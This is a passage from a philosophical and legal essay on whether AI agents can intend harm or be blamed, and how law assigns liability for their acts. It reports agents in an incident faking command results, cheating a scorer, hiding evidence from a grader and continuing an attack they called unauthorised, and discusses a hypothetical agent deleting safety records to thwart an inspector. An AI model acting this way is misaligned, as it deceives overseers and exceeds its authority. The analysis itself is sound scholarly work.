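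A stated plan is therefore stronger evidence for an intention than the absence of one is against it. When an agent writes that it will fool the scorer and then tries to, the statement and the act are both evidence that it intended to. METR found very little reasoning about hiding things from people, but this is only weak evidence that no agent was trying to hide anything. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent aims to deceive people, and that an agent with this aim would write it down a quarter of the time. If the agent's transcript doesn't mention such an aim, the probability falls only to about 16%.

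In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked the results of some commands. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but better ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so outsiders must rely on paraphrases for much of the rest.

### Behaviour, goals and minds

The agents' actions are fairly well established. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of their activity on the main message board, and OpenAI's account of events broadly matches METR's.

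Their goals are less certain, and seem to have depended on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is evidence against a fixed goal of passing tests by any means. An interpretationist can say that the model had the goal only in one setting, and Shanahan can say that the new instructions led the model to play a different character.

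OpenAI also found that models had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during training, where doing so sometimes earned a reward. *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026), a blog post about the incident, argues that press coverage exaggerated the models' agency and obscured the role of the people who trained and tested them. That criticism is fair, but knowing how a tendency arose doesn't show whether it is a reflex. The agents' warnings to newcomers are more useful evidence. Some told newcomers not to look at the flag because they mistakenly thought a scoring program would read the transcript and detect the cheating if the flag appeared there. A reflex to cheat would be unlikely to produce a warning based on what a reader might infer. The warning is closer to the poker player's bluff than to the dog's whining, even though the reader was imaginary.

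None of this shows that the agents experienced anything. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others, but language models learn to write from people who write like that. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to see a mind behind such text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. A functionalist could count the agents' planning as intention even if they felt nothing, whereas Hilbert would still find only the intentions of the people who built and tested them. More transcripts would not settle that disagreement, but OpenAI didn't have to settle it before acting. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack.

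## Whether an artificial agent can itself be to blame

Some philosophers argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face can happen without anybody deserving blame for it.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced that term for such cases, using ordinary machines to explain it. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user expects that. A manual describes how a machine will behave, and so transfers both control and responsibility to the user.

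A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this pattern. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic by trial and error. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because learning by trial and error requires some.

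Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a worse case, in which an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned; it knows that they are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks the programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but not if they warned the army of the risk or if the machine learned to make choices they never encouraged. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, but the more freely a machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.

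The combined argument runs as follows.

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could have predicted or controlled it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control some of the harm it does.
3. So they are not to blame for that harm.
4. A machine is to blame only if we could punish it, and we can punish only something that can suffer.
5. The machine cannot suffer.
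6. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias argues that people cannot fairly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do, and Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon cannot be held responsible either. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand enough to deserve punishment for them. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

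### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates the need to compensate victims from the desire to punish. Legislators can meet the need for compensation with strict liability or an insurance fund. The desire to punish is harder to satisfy because people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and Danaher argues that only someone who intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent, deserves it. He expects robots to cause more and more harm for which neither they nor their makers meet that standard. Even where the makers are at fault, the fault may be divided among so many team members that no one's share matches the seriousness of a death.

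Danaher concedes that a believer in retribution could deny that anything is missing here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that people whose desire for retribution is unsatisfied may punish a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that convict nobody. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions that desire with a debunking argument against the intuitions behind it. But people may still act on mistaken intuitions, so a successful debunking would not remove the danger of scapegoating.

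### What each account leaves of the gap

Danaher's doubts about blaming robots depend on an intention-based account, because he doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions that blame requires. Sparrow stipulates that his bomber knows what it is doing and intends to kill, so an intention-based account would hold it responsible. The bomber escapes blame only because Sparrow also requires that a responsible agent be able to suffer.

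The table applies four versions of the two accounts to the software agent that deleted the accident reports after a manager typed "tidy the archive".

| Account | The manager | The software agent | When nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, purpose only | Not responsible, having wanted only a tidy archive | Responsible if it meant to hide the reports | Whenever the agent had no such aim |
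| Intention, widened to recklessness and negligence | Responsible if careless about the risk | Responsible if it was capable of noticing the risk | When the people were careful and the agent had no such capacity |
| Foreseeable outcome | Responsible if a reasonable manager would have expected the loss | Unclear, since there is no "reasonable program" to compare it with | When no reasonable person would have expected the loss |
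| Actual outcome | Responsible | Responsible | Never |

Judging by the actual outcome closes the responsibility gap completely, but it also makes Williams's careful lorry driver responsible for the child's death. This approach identifies whose acts led to the harm, and perhaps who should pay compensation. For anyone who thinks blame requires fault, the gap in blame remains.

### Whether somebody was careless after all

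Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur, but only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. He holds that if an engineer negligently builds a dangerous car, the car's autonomy does not excuse her. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

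Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs asks the impossible of engineers, because nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. Champagne compares this to parents, who cannot foresee what their grown children will do.

This objection rests on confusing the prediction of a particular act with the prediction that acts of that kind will happen. Suppose the software agent destroys something important in one of every 1,000 tidying jobs, and the company runs 5,000 jobs a year. Nobody can predict which folder will be lost, but the company should expect five such losses a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Matthias sets statistics of this kind aside because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But a person can be reckless about a risk without knowing when the harm will happen. The argument's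 first premise is therefore too strong.

Some harms occur even when everyone has been careful. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home whose robots help residents to stand. One resident, Tom, states his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter attributes the harm to the people who delegated the lifting to the robot, both those in the home and those who designed and approved it. But she would blame them only if they had been negligent, had left moral values out of their risk assessment, or had no purpose good enough to justify the risk.

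If they pass that test, nobody is to blame for Tom's injury. Champagne would call this a problem by definition, because he thinks a "responsibility gap" that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. This is at most a point about how to use the phrase. When a car's brakes fail without warning, we don't think someone must be to blame, and Tom's injury looks like the same sort of accident.

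Sparrow's bombing doesn't look like an accident. The officer who sent the aircraft may have been reckless, but recklessness is a lesser fault than deliberately killing prisoners. If the machine killed them deliberately, blaming the officer for recklessness leaves no one blamed for the more serious wrong. The negligence reply therefore works well for machines that merely go wrong, but less well for machines that act on their own reasons.

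### Taking responsibility

If nobody is already responsible for what an autonomous machine does, someone might be able to accept responsibility voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, describes them as holding that a commander can and must agree in advance to be liable to blame and punishment.

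Kiener rejects that view, and it seems doubtful that people can come to deserve blame by agreeing to it. If Ruth confesses to protect her manager, she may get the blame, but she does not become guilty. Danaher warns that a rule making senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops could produce verdicts like the one against the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. After the Second World War, the United States tried and executed him for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes.

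Kiener's alternative to blame is that people can make themselves *answerable* for harm caused by AI, even after it has happened. He compares this to consent, where saying the right words changes what people owe one another. The head of the warehouse company could tell the injured worker, "This is mine to answer for", and would then owe him an explanation even if nobody at the company was at fault. Trystan Goetze reaches a related conclusion from agent-regret, that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for what their systems do even when they are not to blame for it.

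An optional power to take responsibility closes the gap only when somebody chooses to use it. The companies with the most to answer for may stay silent, or pay a junior employee to accept responsibility. If we reply that the head of the company *must* accept it, we are relying on a responsibility that existed before anyone took it. Kiener (2025) later defends such a responsibility, calling it strict moral answerability. This would give the worker someone to question, but not someone who deserves punishment, so it leaves Danaher's retribution gap open.

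### Companies as a model

We already blame some agents that are not human. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and can control which one it chooses. They also argued that a group's judgements are not simply those of its members. Suppose three managers at the warehouse company must decide whether to delete a folder, and company rules allow deletion only if it is out of date and copied elsewhere.

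| | Out of date? | Copied elsewhere? | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each condition and then apply the rule, the company deletes the folder, even though two of the three think it should not. We have to explain the decision by the company's own procedure rather than by what most of the managers wanted, and this gives some reason to treat the company as an agent.

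In 2021 List extended this account to AI, arguing tentatively that an artificial system could be a responsible agent under similar conditions. He also suggested that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of moral agency or somebody else has agreed to take on the liability. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their authority and carried on. This might suggest that they met the condition about judgement, but they may have been repeating a rule without treating it as a reason, as a child can recite a rule about sharing before she understands why people should share.

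Companies, unlike programs, are also made up of people. When a court condemns a company, some of its members can understand the condemnation, feel ashamed and change the procedure. Even so, blaming companies often fails to satisfy anyone. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined. Blaming a program would probably satisfy people even less, because it has nobody inside it to feel ashamed.

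### What blaming a machine could achieve

Whether a machine has to understand, care or suffer depends on what the blame is for.

| Purpose of blame | Must it understand? | Must it care? | Must it be able to suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give it what it deserves | Yes | Probably | For punishment, according to Sparrow |
| To protest against the wrong | Only if the protest is addressed to it | Its act must show how it regards the victim | No |
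| To deter it | It must expect the penalty | It must have goals that the penalty would frustrate | No |
| To correct it | No | No | No |

Sparrow thinks a machine can deserve punishment only if its suffering is real enough that we would feel we owed it compensation if we found we had punished the wrong machine. But he gives little argument for tying blame to punishment. Suppose a drug left Ruth unable to feel pain or distress for a week, and during that week she hid the reports, knowing exactly what she was doing. She would still seem to deserve blame, even if punishing her had to wait.

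The example does not show that a program could deserve blame. Ruth knows from the rest of her life why a broken wrist matters, but a program that had never cared about anything might know only that people disapprove of breaking wrists. If deserving blame requires understanding why an injury is bad, it may require the capacity to care, even if it does not require the capacity to suffer.

Angela Smith treats blame as a form of protest. Wrongdoers act as though their victims don't count, and people who blame them reject that claim. They may address their protest to the wrongdoer, the rest of the community, or both. The injured worker could therefore protest about the program to the people around him without expecting it to respond. But the deletion made a claim he could reject only if it expressed a view of his worth. If the program merely misread a folder name, he has better grounds for protesting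 against the company that gave it access to safety records.

Champagne argues that nobody can deter a machine that feels no pain, but this seems wrong, at least for machines that plan. If an agent expects to be shut down for deleting safety records, and shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, it has a reason not to delete them, whether or not shutdown would hurt. The threat also gives it a reason to hide what it has done, which is a practical objection to relying on threats. Deterring the makers may be easier, since they have money and reputations to lose.

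### Why retraining and shutdown need not be punishment

Correction is the easiest of these purposes to achieve with a machine, and it does not require blame. Engineers would retrain the software agent even if it had deleted the folder through a simple misreading, and they would stop once it reliably left safety records alone. Punishment, as Danaher describes it, involves suffering and public condemnation for a wrong. It depends on what the offender did, so later improvement does not cancel it.

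Shutting down a model can be a restraint or a punishment, and we can tell which by asking when the shutdown should end. Suppose OpenAI could prove that a model it had blocked would never attack anyone again. If the block was only a restraint, there would be no more reason for it, but someone who wanted the model punished would still have a reason to keep it blocked. Similarly, the "penalties" that engineers use in training need not be punishment. They are numbers that make some outputs less likely, and engineers apply them to innocent mistakes as readily as to bad ones.

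If a program turned out to have interests, retraining it or shutting it down might harm it. The harm would not make either act a punishment. Quarantine harms people who carry a disease, and the authorities owe them a justification, but nobody thinks quarantine is punishment for a crime.

### Two ways to be wrong about a mind

If we blame the software agent and it has no mind, we do it no injustice, but our accusation is false, and the people who should have kept it away from the safety records may escape notice. Danaher points out that manufacturers could encourage this by building robots that look human enough to attract the blame.

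Suppose instead that we excuse the agent, but it does have a mind and meant to hide the reports. We then tell the worker that the software failed when somebody wronged him. We also treat the agent as a broken tool when it might have been able to answer for what it did. Sparrow notes that a machine capable of deserving punishment would also have moral claims on us, so losing it in battle would be as serious as losing a soldier.

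The expected-loss calculation for a company that may have no mind absurdly favoured blaming it, because it put the loss from blaming something mindless at zero. Let that loss be *D* instead, since such blame diverts attention from the people responsible. With the other figures unchanged, including a 70% chance that the software agent has no mind, the expected losses are

blaming: 0.7 × *D* + 0.135

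excusing: 0.285

These figures favour excusing the agent once *D* exceeds about 0.21. So even a moderate risk of letting the makers off is enough to favour excusing it, before we ask whether it deserves blame at all. We can excuse the agent and still restrain it or blame careless people.

### Obligations without a mind

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes that societies stop trying to discover whether an AI system is really a person. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer to solve practical problems, and argues that communities can grant some of these without the others. For example, an AI agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote and without anyone deciding that it was conscious.

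Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no human to hold responsible. Maritime law handles a similar problem by letting courts arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

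The obvious objection is that makers could use such agents to escape liability. Suppose a developer gives an agent $10,000 and its own legal personality, and the agent does $1 million of damage. If the victims can claim only against the agent, they recover at most 1% of their losses, and the developer can start another copy the next day. Arresting a ship works partly because ships are expensive and their owners want them back. The comparison with ships is more convincing for agents whose owners nobody can find than for those whose makers are known, unless the agent's liability is added to the makers' own.

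Leibo and colleagues also say that an agent could have *culpability* without anyone attributing consciousness to it. A community can certainly make an agent liable because doing so is useful. But if usefulness were enough to make the agent culpable, Ruth would be culpable too whenever blaming her would reassure the public. An agent held liable for the broken wrist may be no more to blame for it than an arrested ship is for a collision.

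## Holding people liable for what AI systems do

Suppose a law fines anyone who destroys safety records to keep them from an inspector. If Ruth deletes the accident reports herself, a prosecutor has to prove that this was her purpose. If a manager tells a software agent to "tidy the archive" and it deletes the reports, the manager had no such purpose, and a court can't fine a program. The inspector can't read the reports in either case, but in the second nobody seems to have broken the law.

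Many legal rules depend on intention. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives examples from free speech, copyright and criminal law. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone infringes wilfully, but Ayres and Balkin think a language model can't do anything wilfully. A company might therefore reduce its liability by giving a job to a program instead of an employee. Negligence can also be difficult to prove. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites Yavar Bathaee's argument, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), that advanced systems are so opaque that it is hard to establish what was foreseeable and what caused the harm.

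Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a person who answered like this would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. But English law requires an intention to encourage the crime, and a chatbot can't have intentions in the legal sense. The judge who sentenced Chail found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

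### What a reasonable company would have done

Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to the people who design, deploy and use a program, so nobody would have to prove what those people, or the program, were thinking. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would require reasonable conduct from the people behind the program. Courts could also presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does.

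In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes, and it invents several, with dates. If that person is a public figure, American defamation law normally requires proof of "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a model. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't research a topic before it produces text.

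B would therefore have to prove that the designers failed to take reasonable care, for instance in choosing the training data, filtering the output or testing the model. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design. The person who asked the question would be liable only if they published the answer. If they set out to get damaging claims about B, true or false, Ayres and Balkin would count that as actual malice. Any other user would have to take reasonable steps to check the answer before publishing it.

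Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect human liberty. If people could be punished for honest mistakes, they would be afraid to say lawful and useful things. A program has no such fear, but the company that pays the damages does, and it might block every question about a politician's record, including those with true answers. Ayres and Balkin reply, correctly, that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker just because other people want to listen, but this doesn't show that listeners lose nothing when a company has to meet a stricter standard.

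The main objection is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose the software agent's developer could keep deleted files for thirty days for $3,000 a year. The agent does 5,000 jobs a year, and each serious mistake costs $2,000.

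| Rate of serious mistakes | Expected mistakes a year | Expected loss | Is it careless to leave out the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 jobs | 5 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 jobs | 0.5 | $1,000 | No |

With a new kind of agent, people may learn how often it causes harm only after it has done a lot of damage. A court also can't judge a developer only by what other developers do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radio receivers, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

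### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Another option is to keep the knowledge requirement and apply it to the programmer. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) describes an error in Quoine's own software that gave B2C2 a windfall. Other traders' programs had accepted B2C2's offers at about 250 times the market rate, a figure given by Summaria Iuridica.

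Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that a unilateral mistake made the contracts invalid. That argument normally requires one side to have known that the other was mistaken, but nobody on either side was thinking about these trades when the programs made them.

As WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains, four of the five judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. A trader who notices the other side's mistake and leaves the program running to exploit it therefore can't rely on having written the program innocently. The majority found that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge,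 so Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. This is an objective standard, like Ayres and Balkin's, and in this case it would have helped the company whose software had failed.

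The majority's test suits the programs in this case, which Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) calls deterministic. Such a program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so its programmer can work out in advance what it will offer. The developer of a language model usually can't do this, and may know nothing about the particular offer a court is examining.

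### Treating a program's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat some of what a program does as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind or making it a legal person. Courts already do something similar in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had seemed serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review.

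On this approach, a court examines the program's behaviour and attributes it to the company that deployed the program. The claimant has to show that enough of five factors are present:

- Autonomy: the program chose its own means or started tasks itself.
- Persistence: it kept pursuing a goal and adapted when something got in the way.
- Reliance: its design led people to trust it.
- Opacity: nobody can properly explain or reconstruct what it did.
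- Context: it was working somewhere risky, such as a hospital, or with vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with experiments. They asked an agent to build a web server and introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted files. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to another goal. In a hundred negotiations between two agents over a software licence, the agents used tactics nobody had specified, including inventing budget limits. A company that deploys such agents should expect some persistence and bluffing. But the first experiment shows only that an agent can keep trying to build a server, which is little evidence that another agent meant to cause harm.

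They do not extend this approach to criminal guilt. For that, they would examine the minds of the people who deployed the program and ask whether those people were reckless. People who deliberately avoided testing it could not use their ignorance as a defense.

Mukherjee and Chang also use features of the program in place of a state of mind, but treat them as evidence about the people who made or used it.

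| Feature of the program | What it is a proxy for | Where a court would look |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The reward function and the data used to adjust the model |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Risk scores and logged warnings |
| Safety architecture | Care | Filters, human approval and testing |

If developers rewarded a program for getting round copyright protection, for example, that would be direct evidence that they intended infringement. If they told it to maximise engagement "at all costs" and it produced harmful content, that might suggest recklessness or negligence. Mukherjee and Chang call their method a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the program to the human choices behind it.

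Critics can object that both proposals invent mental states. Two of Gervais and Nay's factors, opacity and context, are not evidence of what a program intended. For example, a program is no more likely to have intended harm because nobody understands it. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors justify attributing intention but do not prove that it exists. But intentional wrongs can lead to punitive damages and leave defendants with fewer defences, so a company might be punished for an intention that nobody had.

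Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is more convincing when a reward function records what a developer wanted. Their claim that developers should be taken to know the risks described in their training data is less convincing. A large language model's training data describes nearly every familiar danger, so its developer would count as having foreseen almost anything.

### Tracing the human decisions

Hilbert looks for intentions only in people. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, and someone makes deliberate choices at each layer.

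| Layer | Who makes the choices | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | What the system will learn to increase or reduce |
| 1. Training | Developers | The data, the design and how to correct the system's behaviour |
| 2. Deployment | The company offering the system | Its users, instructions and safeguards |
| 3. Use | Users | What to ask it to do |
| 4. Aftercare | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and put it right |

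A court would then ask of each person or company whether this decision was theirs, whether it caused the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and what share of the responsibility they should bear. The more specifically someone intended the output, the more responsible they are for it. If they did not intend it, their responsibility depends on what they knew or should have known.

Hilbert explains this grading with dice. The maker of a die that can land only one way intends every result, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not the rolls. Suppose rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. The probability of this in any five rolls is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 0.08%. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the probability for one particular number.) If 100,000 customers each roll the die five times, the maker should expect about 77 accidents, but can't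 know which customers will have them. Hilbert suggests a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the user.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds its developers have shaped. In another example, a user asks a chatbot about a school shooting, then about a particular school's map and local gun shops. The chatbot doesn't connect the questions because the company that designed the chat service removed its memory between them. Hilbert would place more responsibility on that company than on the developer of the underlying model. People also remain responsible when one AI system trains another, because somebody gave the first system its task.

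Hilbert's layers help a court find everyone who might be responsible, but I doubt intention does much to determine who is liable. He says people can be liable if their intentional decisions made a kind of harm a foreseeable risk. Most careless acts fit that description. For example, a driver who decides to skip a brake check makes an intentional decision, and we call him negligent. When nobody intended the harm, Hilbert's approach is therefore close to Ayres and Balkin's.

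The main objection is that dividing responsibility among so many parties can leave each with too little. Suppose the injured worker has lost $50,000, and a court assigns 10% of the responsibility to the model's developer, 40% to the firm that built the agent, 40% to the warehouse company and 10% to the manager. If each pays only its own share and the firm that built the agent is bankrupt, the worker gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, he could recover the full amount from the warehouse company, which would then have to seek contributions from the others.

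Hilbert acknowledges this problem and three others, and suggests remedies for each:

- Many contributors: as under American law on cleaning up pollution, each would be liable for its share and would have to prove it if it claimed to owe less.
- Opaque systems: if a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts would presume that it was defective unless the company could show that it had taken adequate care.
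- Changes after release: if another company removes a model's safeguards, responsibility would move from the developer to that company.
- Slow lawsuits: a specialised public agency would be able to act before harm occurs, for example by requiring approval for the riskiest systems.

The second remedy would help the worker most, since he has no access to the program. The European Commission proposed a presumption about causation in its AI Liability Directive but later withdrew the proposal, as Gervais and Nay note.

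### Chatbots in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that bereaved relatives could apply for a reduced fare after buying a ticket. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it did not need to find out what the chatbot meant or knew.

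A more serious case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, but it did not find the company liable. According to Gervais and Nay, the court focused on whether the design made emotional dependence foreseeable and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

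Hilbert, who has been an expert witness in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, cites *Garcia* as one of four American cases in which courts have refused to let AI companies escape responsibility. He is right about the direction of these cases, but they establish less than he suggests. Three, including *Garcia*, were rulings that allowed a claim to go ahead. In the fourth, *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a jury awarded damages over the design of Instagram and YouTube and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

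### Dangerous animals and strict liability

Under strict liability, the worker would have to prove only that the company's agent deleted the reports and that the deletion led to his injury.

American law already holds keepers strictly liable for harm done by wild animals, and for harm done by other animals that they know to be abnormally dangerous. If courts treated the software agent like a wild animal, the company would have to pay for the first folder the agent wrongly deleted. If they treated it like a dog, strict liability would apply only once the company knew that the agent tended to destroy important files. The choice should depend on how dangerous such agents generally are, which may be as hard to establish as the standard of reasonable care.

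Gervais and Nay also point out that an AI agent, unlike a tiger, has designers. A rule that held only the keeper liable would exempt the engineers who chose the agent's objectives. In Hilbert's scheme, the wild-animal rule assigns all responsibility to the layers from deployment onwards.

Krook proposes extending strict liability to some crimes, so that users would be liable when a risk is common knowledge and developers when their systems cause public harm. One objection is that convicting people who did nothing wrong condemns them falsely. A more cautious bill, introduced in the US Senate in 2023, dealt with violations of securities law involving AI. According to Ayres and Balkin, it would have removed the need to prove a guilty mind but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

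The most common objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful activities. Suppose an agent that sorts accident reports saves a warehouse company $500 a year. It also identifies dangerous conveyor belts, which saves other companies $900, but its mistakes cost other people $800. The agent does more good than harm, but if the company has to pay the full $800 and receives only $500 of the benefit, it will switch the agent off.

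A compensation fund can reduce this effect. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for a fund that compensates people who may have been injured. Hilbert reports that about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. But if careful and careless AI developers all paid the same tax, they would have less reason to be careful.

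Compensation also comes only after the harm, and some defendants are hard to sue. *Law-Following AI* (2025) notes that immunity rules often protect governments and their officials. It proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights, and requiring developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws. Before deleting a company's accident reports, such an agent might check whether the company had to keep them. If it deleted reports that the company had to keep, a court would still have to decide who should pay.

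### Who answers for the deleted reports

In most of the United States, the injured worker could claim workers' compensation, which doesn't require proof of fault. Suppose that scheme doesn't exist, so he has to sue for his broken wrist. A prosecutor also seeks the fine for destroying records in order to keep them from an inspector.

| Approach | Whose mind the court examines | Damages for the worker | The fine |
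|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standards | Nobody's; it imagines a reasonable person | Yes, from anyone whose carelessness led to the injury | Possible if the company was careless |
| Attributed intention | The program's, as a legal fiction | Yes, if the factors are strong enough | No, since Gervais and Nay exclude criminal guilt |
| Traced human intention | That of each person who shaped the result | Yes, in shares, from those who should have foreseen such a loss | Only for someone who wanted to obstruct the inspector |
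| Strict liability | Nobody's | Yes | No, unless it extends to this crime |

If the company gave an untested agent permission to delete the only copies of its safety records, the worker should get damages under all four approaches. The results differ when everyone has been careful. Suppose the company tested the agent thoroughly and kept a backup, but lightning destroyed the backup. The worker gets nothing under objective standards and full compensation under strict liability. He probably gets nothing under Hilbert's approach either, because nobody failed to take a reasonable precaution. He might still win under Gervais and Nay's approach, because the agent chose to delete the folder, nobody can explain why, and the records concerned safety.

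The fine is more of a problem because Ayres and Balkin would replace the requirement of purpose with one of reasonable conduct. Taken literally, this means a careless company could have to pay a fine meant for deliberate obstruction. Ruth would not have to pay it for the same carelessness, because a prosecutor would still have to prove her purpose. Ayres and Balkin want to stop companies from reducing their duties by using AI, but here the company would be worse off than if it had employed a careless clerk. A separate, smaller fine for careless destruction would avoid this.

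Hilbert would ask what the manager wanted. "Tidy the archive" expresses no wish to hide anything, so the fine doesn't apply. If the manager had typed "make sure the inspector finds nothing", his purpose would be clear, and the court could fine him without asking whether the program had intentions.

The case is harder if the agent writes in its log on Saturday that deleting the folder will leave the inspector with nothing to read, and schedules the deletion for Sunday. If the manager reads the log and lets the agent continue, the majority's reasoning in *Quoine* suggests that his knowledge should count, even though he didn't know this when he gave the instruction on Friday. Reading the log would prove his knowledge, but the prosecutor would still need evidence of purpose. If nobody reads the log, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the warning as evidence that the company should have foreseen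 the loss. Hilbert would ask whose job it was to read the log.
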